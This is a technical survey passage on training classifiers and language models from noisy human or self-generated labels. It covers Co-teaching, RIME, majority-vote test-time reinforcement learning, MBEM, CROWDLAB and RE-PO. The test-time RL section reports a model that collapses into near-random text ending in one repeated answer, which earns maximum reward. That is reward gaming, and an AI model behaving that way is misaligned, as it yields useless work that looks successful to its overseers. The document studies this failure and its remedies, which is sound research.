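Han and colleagues therefore train two networks from different random starting points. Each network picks the labels with the smallest loss, but hands them to the other network to train on. If the two have learned different errors, a wrong label that one network accepts will often have a high loss for the other, so it does not keep confirming itself. They compared this with MentorNet, a method that in the version they tested uses a single network to select its own data. They corrupted the labels of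 CIFAR-10 on purpose and measured accuracy on clean photos:

| Wrong labels | No selection | One network (MentorNet) | Two networks (Co-teaching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all other classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all other classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, all moved to one particular class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

The second network made the most difference in the last row. When 50% of labels are wrong but spread over nine classes, the right class is still about nine times as common as any wrong one, but when 45% of cats are labeled "dog", a network can learn the wrong label almost as easily as the right one. On CIFAR-100 with the same kind of error, one network selecting its own labels did no better than no selection (31.6% and 32.0%), and two networks reached only 34.8%. Han and colleagues note that if more than half of the labels are wrong in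 this way, no method can recover the right ones without further assumptions, so the reliable-majority condition applies here too.

The experiments also gave the methods the exact share of wrong labels. Developers would have to estimate it, for example from a small validation set, and a bad estimate can lower accuracy considerably. On handwritten digits with 45% wrong labels, Co-teaching reached 87.6% accuracy when it dropped exactly that share. Dropping a quarter more raised accuracy to 97.9%, because the selection is imperfect and misses some wrong labels. Dropping half more lowered it to 69.5%.

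Using two networks helps only while they differ. Several of the same researchers published a follow-up, *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019), which found that the two networks gradually converge because they differ only in their random initial settings. Once they agree, exchanging labels has the same effect as one network choosing its own. The new method, Co-teaching+, keeps the networks different by training only on photos where their predictions differ.

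That slows the convergence, but it cannot remove an error that both networks have already learned. If both classify huskies as wolves, they agree on every husky, so Co-teaching+ leaves those photos out, and in plain Co-teaching both networks reject the correct labels. In the agreement formula, a second network lowers the covariance c between the judge and what it judges only to the extent that its errors differ, and two networks trained on the same data are likely to share errors.

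### Trusting and reversing preference labels: RIME

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies small-loss selection to preference labels. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and labels the better behaviour, and a reward model learns from these labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. In most of the experiments, the teacher is a program that has access to the correct answer and gives the wrong one at a fixed rate.

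To set a threshold, suppose that the reward model already fits the correct labels well, with a loss of at most ρ on each. It then gives the correct answer a probability of at least e^−ρ, which leaves at most 1 − e^−ρ for the wrong answer. The loss on any wrong label must be at least −ln(1 − e^−ρ), or about −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. With ρ = 0.2 this comes to 1.71, so any label to which the model gives more than an 18% probability must be correct. RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the previous update. Because the robot's behaviour keeps changing, it also adds a margin of three standard deviations of the loss, which narrows to one as training goes on. At every training step, it then sorts the labels:

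- If the loss is below the threshold, the model trains on the label as given.
- If the loss is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, the model gives the label a probability below one in a thousand. RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version.
- If the loss is in between, RIME leaves the label out of that step.

A reversed label is the model's own prediction, so this part of RIME is pseudo-labelling. The derivation also assumes that the model already fits the correct labels, which needs checking. Where the model has learned a mistake, the correct labels have the large losses, so RIME drops or reverses them.

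This makes the reward model's starting point important, so RIME trains the model before any preference labels arrive. Like PEBBLE, the method it builds on, RIME first lets the robot explore, with a built-in reward for reaching unfamiliar positions. RIME trains the reward model to predict this reward. This "warm start" contains no information about which behaviour the teacher prefers, but it is a better basis for learning than random settings.

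Cheng and colleagues tested the parts separately on two tasks, making a two-legged figure walk (measured in points) and making a robot arm press a button (measured in successful attempts). Each figure is an average over five runs:

| Version | Walking, 10% wrong | Walking, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm start, no thresholds | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
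| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Both thresholds, no warm start | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| Warm start and reversing | 886 | 492 | 90% | 35% |
| Warm start and trust threshold | 842 | 693 | 97% | 51% |
| All of RIME | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On the walking task with 10% wrong labels, the thresholds without the warm start did worse than no filtering, although runs varied so much that the difference may be chance. With the warm start, the same thresholds gave the best result. On the button task, the thresholds helped a great deal even without the warm start. The tasks probably differed because of the number of labels, which was 500 to 1,000 for walking and 10,000 to 20,000 for the button. With few labels, the early reward model is bad at separating correct labels from wrong ones.

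At a 30% error rate, RIME's button score fell from 80% to 35% without the trust threshold and to 51% without the threshold for reversing labels. Noise still lowered the full method's score. The 30% results for walking used twice as many labels as the 10% results, but when both used 500 labels, the score fell from 909 at the 10% error rate to 493 at 30%.

These teachers make mistakes at random, so there is no pattern in them for the reward model to learn. Cheng and colleagues say that the noise in real preferences may differ from simulated noise. They did test a simulated "myopic" teacher, who pays more attention to the end of each clip, and RIME did at least as well as PEBBLE on all four tasks. They also asked five students with no background in robotics to judge attempts at a backflip. Nearly 40% of the students' 100 labels disagreed with an expert's reward function, yet RIME learned to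 do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task, and most of the labels were still right.

### Language models trained on their own majority vote

Language models can now go through the whole loop without human labels. *TTRL* (2025) describes a method called test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question many times and the most common answer serves as the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. The sampled answers correspond to raters who are scored by their agreement with the majority.

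Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. With enough samples, the more likely answer wins the vote, so training pushes p towards 1 if it starts above one half and towards 0 if it starts below. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a more general version, in which the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is right.

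Taking more samples does not help when the underlying majority is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this problem from bad luck in sampling in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of five samples is right 68% of the time and a vote of 101 samples about 98%. If each sample has a 40% chance, a vote of five is right 32% of the time and a vote of 101 about 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong underlying majority generally cannot be detected without outside supervision, for the same reason that agreement rates cannot rule out the mirror image.

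Even so, the method can work very well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the majority answer from 32 of its own samples per question, and compared it with the same model trained on true answers. They trained on three sets of competition problems and tested on others. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the starting accuracy for all three training sets, and for two of them it essentially matched the peak of training on true answers.

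On the third and hardest set, called DAPO, test accuracy with the majority-vote reward at first rose as fast as with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of what true answers eventually achieved, then collapsed, while accuracy with true answers kept improving. As test accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward suddenly rose, because the model had begun to produce near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Its answers to a given question then always agreed, so they earned the maximum reward.

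Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent this:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of the problems with true answers and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small trusted sample was enough.
- **Fixing the labels in advance.** They took majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training became stable and performed about as well, since the model could no longer change its own targets.
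- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of the problems on which the original model's answers agreed most. This needs no true answers, and it prevented the collapse for three passes through the data.

Why does training on partly wrong answers work at all? Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that what matters is whether the errors have something in common. Each update combines hundreds of questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Errors specific to one question mostly cancel out over a batch, while errors with a shared pattern add up. To test this, they deliberately corrupted rewards based on true answers, either at random or by a rule that favoured short responses. They then compared the direction of the expected update with the direction under the correct rewards, where 1 means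 the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite:

| Share of rewards wrong | Random errors | Errors that favour short responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

These scores are estimates, so they can come out slightly above 1. Random errors did not change the direction of the update, even at a rate of 31%, but the same number of errors with a pattern turned it slightly backwards. Majority voting had errors in 7.5% of rewards and scored 1.00, so its errors behaved like random ones. An off-the-shelf reward model scored 0.98. Wilson and colleagues attribute this small but measurable shortfall to the model favouring certain kinds of response on every question.

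This is good evidence that shared errors do more damage than frequent ones. Over a whole run, though, training on majority votes still works less well than training on true answers. After 20 steps on another model, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 percentage points, compared with 26 for training on true answers. But it had raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 3 points, compared with 10 for true answers. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

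Results look worse when a model trains repeatedly on a small fixed set of problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems across three models. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% were solvable at first but were later answered less accurately. This didn't show in the averages, because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. The weakest model's accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, yet it got worse on more than half of them. The strongest model got worse on only 0.8%.

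On the problems that ended badly for the weakest model, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the final third. Problems that had deteriorated rarely recovered. A model can therefore lock in wrong answers to individual questions without the general collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

The findings of Lin and colleagues and of Wilson and colleagues are compatible. Wilson and colleagues trained briefly on large batches of varied problems, and expected majority voting to fail when the same problems are repeated until errors accumulate. Lin and colleagues trained on such a repeated set. The remedy Lin and colleagues propose tracks how often each problem's majority answer changes, protects minority answers while the vote is unsettled, and often skips problems where a contested vote has settled. Without using true answers, it cut the share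 of deteriorating problems in the weakest model from 60.2% to 28.0%, but it cannot detect whether a settled answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check by verifying answers with tools, so that a popular false answer does not automatically earn the reward.

### From single labels to whole raters

Judging raters has a statistical advantage over judging each label on its own, as RIME does, because random errors average out over a rater's record. In the earlier table, the raters with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 and independent errors had expected agreement with the model of 0.74 and 0.62. If each labels ten different items, the better rater gets the higher score only about 63% of the time. With 100 items each, this rises to about 96%.

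Collecting more labels does not average out the errors that a rater shares with the reward model. If a weaker rater outscores a stronger one by making the same mistakes as the model, more labels only make that lead more certain.

A mistaken verdict on a rater also affects more labels than a mistaken verdict on a single label. Suppose a rater correctly labels 100 items, and the model is wrong on ten of them. A filter that drops every disagreement loses ten good labels and keeps 90. If developers instead halve the weight of any rater whose agreement is below 95%, all 100 labels lose half their influence, including the 90 that the model agreed with. The rater's later labels on a new subject also count half, although the model has no record on that subject by which to judge anyone. If a method allows negative weights, as the competency model does, a sufficiently bad score reverses all of the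 rater's labels.

This also undermines the cancellation that Wilson and colleagues found. If a filter wrongly drops unrelated labels from many people, the mistakes have no common direction, so they can cancel out. But a rater's weight applies to all of that rater's labels, so if the rater knows something the others don't, that knowledge loses influence every time it comes up. RIME can restore a rejected label at the next training step if the model has changed, but a rater with a low weight has little influence on how the model changes, and so little chance of moving it toward their view.

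## Estimating worker quality from disagreement with the model: MBEM and CROWDLAB

Judging raters by a model makes most sense when each item has only one label. Paying several people to label the same item lets developers compare their answers, but a fixed budget then covers fewer items. With one label per item, developers can check a rater only against a model trained on everyone's labels, unless they buy trusted labels.

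### Telling workers apart with one label per item

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, proposed a method for this situation called Model Bootstrapped EM (MBEM). It adapts the Dawid–Skene model, a 1979 method that estimates workers' error rates together with the correct labels. MBEM works like this:

1. Train a classifier on the raw labels. If an item has several labels, each class counts in proportion to its votes.
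2. Run the classifier on the items and treat its predictions as the correct labels.
3. For each worker, count how often they gave each label to the items in each predicted class. If the worker labelled 90% of the predicted cats "cat" and 10% "dog", those shares are the worker's estimated error rates for cats.
4. Use the error rates to calculate how probable each class is for each item, given the labels it received.
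5. Retrain the classifier, weighting each possible class by its probability, and go back to step 2.

Khetan and colleagues needed only two rounds to get substantial improvements.

"Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data" explains the idea with workers who are always right and workers who guess. Suppose 100 workers each label 500 photos as "cat" or "dog", no photo has two labels, and half of the workers guess. Majority voting cannot tell the workers apart, because the majority label for each photo is the only label it received, so every worker always agrees with the majority. Ordinary EM starts from the majority vote, so it also estimates that every worker is perfect.

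A classifier can do better because it learns from all 50,000 photos. Three quarters of the labels are right and the errors follow no pattern, so the classifier can learn what cats look like. Suppose it gets 95% of the photos right. The careful workers then match it about 95% of the time and the guessers about 50% of the time. With 500 labels each, chance typically moves a guesser's score by about two percentage points, so the two groups are easy to separate. In step 4, a "cat" label from a careful worker makes "cat" 95% probable, while one from a guesser leaves both classes equally likely and has no effect on training. The second classifier therefore learns almost entirely from the careful workers.

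This depends on the classifier being more accurate than the labels it learned from. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested how far this can go, using images of handwritten digits. When they changed 80% of the training labels to other digits at random, the network misread only 8.23% of new images, compared with 1.01% when all the labels were correct. Among images of any given digit, the correct label was still more than twice as common as any particular wrong one. Guan and colleagues stress that this works only if the errors are random.

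### What the guarantee requires

Khetan and colleagues prove that after two rounds, both the classifier and the estimated error rates are close to what they should be. The theorem covers tasks with two equally common classes, and it has several conditions:

- Workers must be better than chance on average. More exactly, take each worker's error rate on whichever class they find harder. The average of these rates must be below one half.
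- The chosen type of classifier must be able to fit the truth. The bound on the error in workers' estimated rates includes 16 times the error of the best such classifier. If even the best one is wrong on more than one item in 16, the bound is useless, however many labels there are.
- Each worker must supply enough labels. For 100 workers and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 48,000 labels from each. This is a worst-case figure, and the method worked in experiments with about 500.
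- Every step must use fresh samples. Two rounds of training and two rounds of estimating error rates each take a separate quarter of the data.
- Developers must assign workers to items at random, and a worker's chance of error must depend only on the item's true class.

When Khetan and colleagues ran the algorithm, the classifier in step 2 predicted the same items it had trained on rather than fresh samples. If the classifier has memorised every label, all workers look perfect, as they do under majority voting. Partial memorisation also makes bad workers look better than they are. Suppose the classifier in the cat and dog example repeats the given label on 60% of the photos and is right on 95% of the rest. Careful workers then match it 98% of the time and guessers 80% of the time. The ranking is still correct, but the algorithm treats guessers as 80% accurate, so a guesser's "cat" counts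 as evidence for "cat" when it should count for nothing.

Khetan and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's training error must be small on correct labels and large on wrong ones. Small-loss selection relies on the same property. Networks tend to have it early in training and lose it later, so a developer who runs MBEM with a network has to stop training before the network loses it.

The last condition in the list rules out most shared errors. A worker who mistakes 10% of dogs for cats must be equally likely to make that mistake with any dog. The condition fails if many workers mislabel the same breed. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) makes a similar assumption about people who classify texts, and notes that it essentially requires their errors to come from plain mistakes or inattention rather than biases tied to the content. *Incentives for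 Federated Learning* (2020) also requires independent errors, and warns that scoring one classifier against another does not generally reward accuracy.

### MBEM with simulated and real workers

On CIFAR-10, Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 workers who were either always right or chose among the ten classes at random. With one label per photo, MBEM performed nearly as well as a version that used the workers' true error rates, even in tests where only about 20% of the workers were reliable and so only 28% of the labels were right. MBEM's lead over other methods was smaller when each simulated worker knew some classes and guessed on the rest, because there was more to estimate about each worker.

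With a fixed number of labels, MBEM did best when each photo had one label. Ordinary EM improved as the number of labels per photo rose from one to five, and it matched MBEM when each photo had many labels. On ImageNet, with 1,000 simulated workers and 1.2 million labels, labelling every photo once also worked better than labelling a ninth of the photos nine times. In theory, labelling once is better if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, but in the experiments it was better even when workers were much less accurate.

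These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, since the simulated guesses had nothing to do with what was in the photos. Khetan and colleagues also tested it on real labels from MS-COCO, a dataset for which people marked which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photo. They trained on 35,000 photos with about nine workers each, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false reports:

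| Labels used for training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| EM | 0.447 |
| MBEM | 0.451 |
| True labels | 0.512 |

MBEM closed 23% of the gap between majority voting and true labels. EM, which doesn't use a classifier to judge workers, closed 18%. MBEM's advantage was larger when photos had fewer labels. The "true" labels are MS-COCO's final annotations, which the dataset's creators produced from the same raw labels. If most workers missed the same kind of object, the final annotations may miss it too, and the test would count the mistake as correct.

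### CROWDLAB: weighing the model against the raters

Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, avoid the problem of memorised labels by using held-out predictions. Their method is meant for datasets in which many items have only one or two labels, although it needs some items with several. It doesn't assume that the model is right, and estimates how far to trust it:

1. Take the majority vote on each item and divide the items into five parts. Train a classifier on four parts, predict the fifth, and repeat until every item has a held-out prediction.
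2. Measure how often each rater agrees with other raters who labelled the same items. If this share is s, the rater's weight is 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − b), where b is the accuracy of always naming the most common class.
3. Weight the classifier by the same formula, using its agreement with the majority vote on items with more than one label. Multiply the result by the square root of the average number of labels per item.
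4. For each item, take the weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and the raters' labels. A label counts as a probability too: if raters typically match the majority 91% of the time, it puts 91% on the chosen class and spreads the rest over the others.

For example, with ten equally common classes, b is 0.1. A rater who agrees with others 91% of the time has a weight of 0.9, and one who agrees 55% of the time has a weight of 0.5. A classifier that matches the majority 82% of the time has a weight of 0.8, or 1.2 if items have 2.25 labels on average. Suppose the classifier has a weight of 1.2 and gives a photo a 70% probability of "cat" and 20% of "dog", but the photo's only rater labelled it "dog". If the rater has a weight of 0.9, the combined probabilities are 50% for "dog" and 40% for "cat", so the label remains "dog". If the rater has a weight of 0.5, they are 41% for "dog"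 and 50% for "cat", so the label changes to "cat".

CROWDLAB then scores each rater with a mixture of two measures: the average combined probability of the labels the rater gave, and how often the rater matches the final label on items that several people labelled. The first measure penalizes a plausible mistake on an ambiguous photo less than a strange mistake on a clear one, and it gets more weight the more reliable the classifier is compared with the average rater.

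However, the combined probability includes the rater's own label. In the example, the weaker rater's "dog" gets a combined probability of 41%, although the held-out classifier gave it only 20%. Cross-validation therefore keeps a label from influencing the classifier's prediction, but the label still counts toward its own final score. This effect is largest on items with a single label. The weights also depend on the raters, because CROWDLAB measures the classifier and each rater by their agreement with other raters. If most raters share an error, the classifier learns it from the majority vote and then gets a higher weight for matching that vote.

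The main test used CIFAR-10H, a dataset of photos with many human labels. To make the task realistically hard, Goh and colleagues started with the 25 least accurate raters and added others, from worst to best, until each of the 10,000 photos had at least one label. This took 511 raters, whose average accuracy was 90.9%. The better of two classifiers reached 94.0% accuracy after training on the majority votes and 94.8% after training on the true labels. The raters' mistakes therefore lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, which suggests that few of them followed a pattern the classifier could learn.

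Goh and colleagues then compared methods for finding majority labels that were wrong. The table shows the share of all such labels that were among the 500 photos each method rated most doubtful:

| Method | Few labels, weaker classifier | Few labels, better classifier | About 50 labels per photo, weaker classifier | About 50 labels per photo, better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among raters | 24% | 21% | 90% | 89% |
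| Dawid–Skene | 43% | 43% | 89% | 89% |
| Held-out classifier alone | 51% | 64% | 45% | 68% |
| CROWDLAB | 59% | 69% | 92% | 93% |

With few labels, the held-out classifier found far more errors than agreement among raters. With about 50 labels per photo, counting votes was nearly as good as CROWDLAB, and using the classifier alone was much worse. CROWDLAB was also best overall at ranking raters by their true accuracy.

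But weighting individual raters did little to help find wrong labels. A simpler version, which treated all the raters on an item as one average rater, did nearly as well. With the better classifier, it found 70% of the wrong labels, compared with 69% for the full method. This surprised Goh and colleagues, who attribute most of the method's success to balancing the classifier against the raters as a group and accounting for how many labels each item has. A developer could get most of that benefit without the risk of discounting a good rater's labels.

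Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, give better evidence that methods without true labels can at least identify the good raters. They used statistical models from exam research, which estimate each person's ability together with each question's difficulty, and fitted them to six datasets with and without the true answers. The two sets of ability estimates agreed closely on five of the datasets, including one of music clips on which the majority vote was right only 70% of the time, slightly below the raters' average accuracy of 73%.

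The exception was CIFAR-10N, which has only three labels per photo and raters of similar accuracy, so it may have had too little information to tell the raters apart. Wullschleger and colleagues start from the majority vote, and note that the method needs a suitable starting point to avoid the mirror-image solution. They also warn that the ability scores could be biased against raters who hold valid minority views.

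### What holding out removes

Developers can leave the item under test, all of the rater's labels, or the labels of a whole group of raters out of the training data. For example, ten raters might compare pairs of responses, with one rater per pair. In a fifth of the pairs the longer response is worse, but some raters choose it anyway. All the raters label the other pairs correctly. Unless the model memorises its labels, it predicts the majority label for that kind of pair in its training data.

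The table gives agreement scores for two versions of this example. In the first, one of the ten raters supplied 60% of the labels and always prefers the longer response, while the other nine make no mistakes. In the second, all ten supplied the same number of labels, and six of them prefer the longer response.

| What the model's training data leaves out | Prolific rater (biased) | Other nine (right) | Six raters (biased) | Other four (right) |
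|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the model memorises | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The item under test | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| All labels from the rater under test | 80% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| All labels from everyone on the rater's side | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Leaving out only the item removes the false perfect scores, but the model still learns to prefer length. The biased raters now rank above the accurate ones, so in this example cross-validation produces a worse ranking than memorisation, which gave all raters the same score.

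Leaving out all of a rater's labels exposes the prolific rater's habit. It does not help the other nine raters, because the prolific rater's labels still dominate the training data of the models that judge them. Limiting each rater's share of the training data would fix this. When six of the ten raters share the bias, leaving out one of the six still leaves five biased raters and four unbiased ones, so the result does not change.

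If developers leave out everyone on the rater's side, each side is judged by a model trained on the other side's labels. Both sides score 80%, because they disagree on a fifth of the pairs. This result is less misleading and shows developers which pairs are in dispute, but they need outside information to tell who is right. They would also have to know first which raters belong together.

In *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen propose paying each worker according to how their label compares with the prediction of a classifier trained only on other workers' labels. Training one classifier per worker takes a lot of computation, so they suggest splitting the workers into two random halves and judging each half by a classifier trained on the other. In a large pool where 60% of workers share an error, about 60% of each half will share it too, so random halves are no better here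 than leaving out one worker. They assume that workers' errors are independent given the true label. They also assume that developers know how common each true label is, which is a small amount of information from outside the loop.

Guan and colleagues use a different design to weight doctors who grade eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy. Two doctors gave the same grade only 55.4% of the time. One network predicts the grade that each of 31 doctors would give, and a second stage of training learns how much weight to give each doctor's predicted grades. For each photograph, this stage combines the predictions for the doctors who did not grade it and compares the result with the average grade from those who did. A doctor's weight therefore depends only on photographs that the doctor never graded, so the network cannot raise it by repeating grades it memorised from that doctor.

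Training adjusts all the weights together, so a doctor whose errors differ from the others' tends to get a larger weight, because an independent opinion improves the average more than another similar one. An ordinary agreement score would tend to penalise that doctor. This weighted version was the most accurate of those tested, judged against grades that three specialists had agreed on through discussion. But the training target is still the opinion of other doctors, so if most of them overlook the same early sign, a doctor who notices it will probably get a smaller weight.

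A score from a model that has never seen a rater's work can also reflect how hard the rater's items were. When Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer of science questions at a time, accuracy ranged from 13.5 points lower to 8.2 points higher than on a random split. They point out that a new writer may produce easy questions. A rater who gets easy items has the same advantage, which is why the MBEM theorem requires random assignment.

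Modelling each rater also does not reliably stop a classifier from memorising labels. Wullschleger and colleagues changed the labels on 10% of the training items in two datasets and compared how closely different methods fitted the changed labels. Only one method both memorised less than training on majority votes and did better on clean test items, and its improvement on the test items was not statistically significant.

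### More agreement under a shared bias

If raters share a bias, asking more of them can make a system more confident in a wrong label. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a preference label that wrongly favours the longer of two responses. Other people or models are asked to review the label, but they also favour longer responses.

In their model, the log-odds that a reviewer approves a label are w if the label is right and −w if it is wrong, plus a shift Δ if a shared bias favours it. Suppose w is 1 and Δ is 2. A reviewer without the bias approves a correct label with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time. A reviewer with the bias approves a wrong label that the bias favours with log-odds of −1 + 2 = 1, which is also 73% of the time. The two situations produce the same pattern of reviews, so they can't be distinguished by collecting more reviews, however many.

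A system that treats the reviews as independent evidence and ignores the bias adds 1 to its log-odds for each approval and subtracts 1 for each rejection. If it starts undecided about the wrong label, ten biased reviews raise its log-odds to 4.6 on average, or 99% confidence that the label is right. Yang and colleagues prove that this confidence can grow without limit. A held-out classifier trained on labels from people with the same bias in effect adds one more biased review.

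Their own method considers both the possibility that the label is right and the possibility that it is wrong but supported by a shared bias. When reviews cannot distinguish between these, the method can request a new label instead of another review of the existing one, or refer the item to an arbitrator. This helps only if the bias affects the new source less. Where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, the method reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. Developers must specify the possible biases and their strengths in advance, so the method cannot correct for a bias they did not anticipate.

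## Reweighting annotators while fine-tuning a language model: RE-PO

MBEM and CROWDLAB use a classifier to check the people who label its training data. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with a language model. While the model learns from raters' preferences, its current predictions help determine how much to trust each label and each rater. Cao and colleagues posted the method in September 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

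### One update

RE-PO assumes that every pair of responses has a true preference, and that each rater reports it correctly with a fixed probability η, the rater's reliability. Let p be the current model's probability that the response the rater chose is the better one. With DPO, a response's score depends on how much more probable the response has become since fine-tuning began, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into p. Each training step then works like this:

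1. For each label in the batch, calculate the probability w that the label is correct:

   w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

2. Train the language model with w as the target for p. Ordinary DPO uses a target of 1.
3. Update the reliability of each rater who has labels in the batch.

In the exact version of step 3, a rater's new reliability is the average of w over all their labels. Recalculating that after every batch would be slow, so in practice Cao and colleagues use a moving average:

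new η = (1 − α) × old η + α × average w of the rater's labels in the batch

In most of their experiments η starts at 0.9 and α is 0.1.

Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 labels a pair correctly, but the model wrongly gives the rater's choice a probability of only 5%. Then w is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32. If this is the rater's only label in the batch, their reliability falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.84. If the same thing happens in the next batch, w is only 0.22 because the rater's reliability is now lower, and their reliability falls again to 0.78. A second rater who started at 0.9 and made the same mistake as the model would have a w of 0.99, and their reliability would rise to 0.91.

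The correct label also has less effect on the model. Each training step changes the gap between the two scores in proportion to w − p, which is 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27 here, compared with 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 in ordinary DPO. Cao and colleagues write that a w close to 0 reverses training, towards the response the rater rejected. When RE-PO is used with DPO, this happens only if the rater's reliability η is below one half, because w is larger than p whenever η is above one half. Below one half, all of the rater's labels push the model towards the rejected response, including labels the model agrees with. In the example, the correct rater's reliability would fall below one half after seven such batches in a row. That is unlikely for someone who labels a random mix of pairs, but less unlikely for a specialist who mostly labels a subject the model gets wrong.

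Two features of the procedure limit the damage. First, the moving average gradually reduces the weight of old estimates. After 22 more batches with the rater's labels, an old reliability estimate has only a tenth of the weight in the new one, so the rater's reliability can recover if the model improves. Second, RE-PO calculates w before the model trains on the batch, and the main experiments went through the data only once, so the model had not yet trained on the label it was checking. That avoids the memorisation problem in MBEM, though the model can still share raters' habits that it learned from earlier labels.

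### Where the reliabilities end up

Suppose the model always gives the response it favours the same probability c, and a rater agrees with the model on a share A of the pairs. If the model stops changing, repeated updates bring the rater's reliability to

η = (A − (1 − c)) / (2c − 1)

as long as this is between 0 and 1. This is the earlier agreement formula, solved for the rater's accuracy, with the covariance set to zero and the model's confidence in place of its accuracy. RE-PO therefore corrects the agreement score for the model's uncertainty, which a plain agreement score does not do. Here are the results for the three raters from the earlier table and a model that is right 80% of the time:

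| Rater | Accuracy | Agreement | Reliability if the model is 80% confident | Reliability if the model is 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, independent errors | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Weaker, independent errors | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Weaker, shared errors | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

When errors are independent, the correction works perfectly if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident model underrates both raters but still ranks them correctly. Shared errors put the weaker rater first in both columns and, with the well-calibrated model, raise that rater's estimated reliability to 97%.

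RE-PO can penalize raters less than the Hao–Duan rule does when disagreement is widespread. In the earlier example, three of the five raters make the same error on 20% of the items. If the model fits the labels fully between exact updates, it assigns a 60% probability to the wrong response on the disputed pairs. RE-PO can then attribute the disagreement to a close call between the responses rather than to rater error, and all five reliabilities approach 1. The model still prefers the wrong response, but the two correct raters keep their influence.

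A correct rater does worse when all the others are wrong. If nine of ten raters share the error and all ten start with a reliability of 0.9, the tenth rater's labels fit the 10% error rate already built into the model. The model's probability for the wrong response then rises to 100%, whereas ordinary DPO would have stopped at 90%. The only correct rater ends up with a reliability of 0.8.

### The recovery theorem

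Cao and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates bring a rater's estimated reliability, η, to its true value. At the true value, each w is the correct probability that the label is right, so the average w equals the share of the rater's labels that are right, and another update leaves η unchanged. The updates cannot settle anywhere else because the likelihood of the labels has only one peak as η varies. The proof fails if the model gives every pair a probability of exactly one half, because w then always equals η and the labels provide no information about the rater's reliability.

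The theorem requires that the model's probabilities already match the true preference distribution, so it does not cover a model that is still learning from the raters it judges. Developers who had a model that met this condition would not need the raters' labels to find the true preferences. The theorem also relies on RE-PO's assumption that a rater is equally likely to be wrong on any pair, which excludes the third rater in the table.

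A model that starts out badly misaligned could misjudge raters from the beginning, a problem that also affects robots that learn whom to trust from an early reward model. Cao and colleagues expect early predictions to be uncertain, with p close to one half, so that w stays close to the rater's reliability. Whether that holds depends on the training method. With DPO, the model starts out identical to the reference copy it is compared with, so p is one half for every pair. Raters with the same initial reliability therefore count equally at first, and the model begins by learning whatever most of them favour. SimPO and CPO, which Cao and colleagues also combine with RE-PO, score responses without a reference copy, so the starting model's own tendencies can affect how much each rater's labels count from the first batch.

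*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves a result that comes closer to covering the loop. Its method weights each label without tracking raters, and the result needs only a first fit that points in the right direction. Ordinary DPO provides such a fit if wrong labels are unrelated to the content of the responses and the data are suitably symmetric, but even a minority of wrong labels can prevent this if they follow a pattern.

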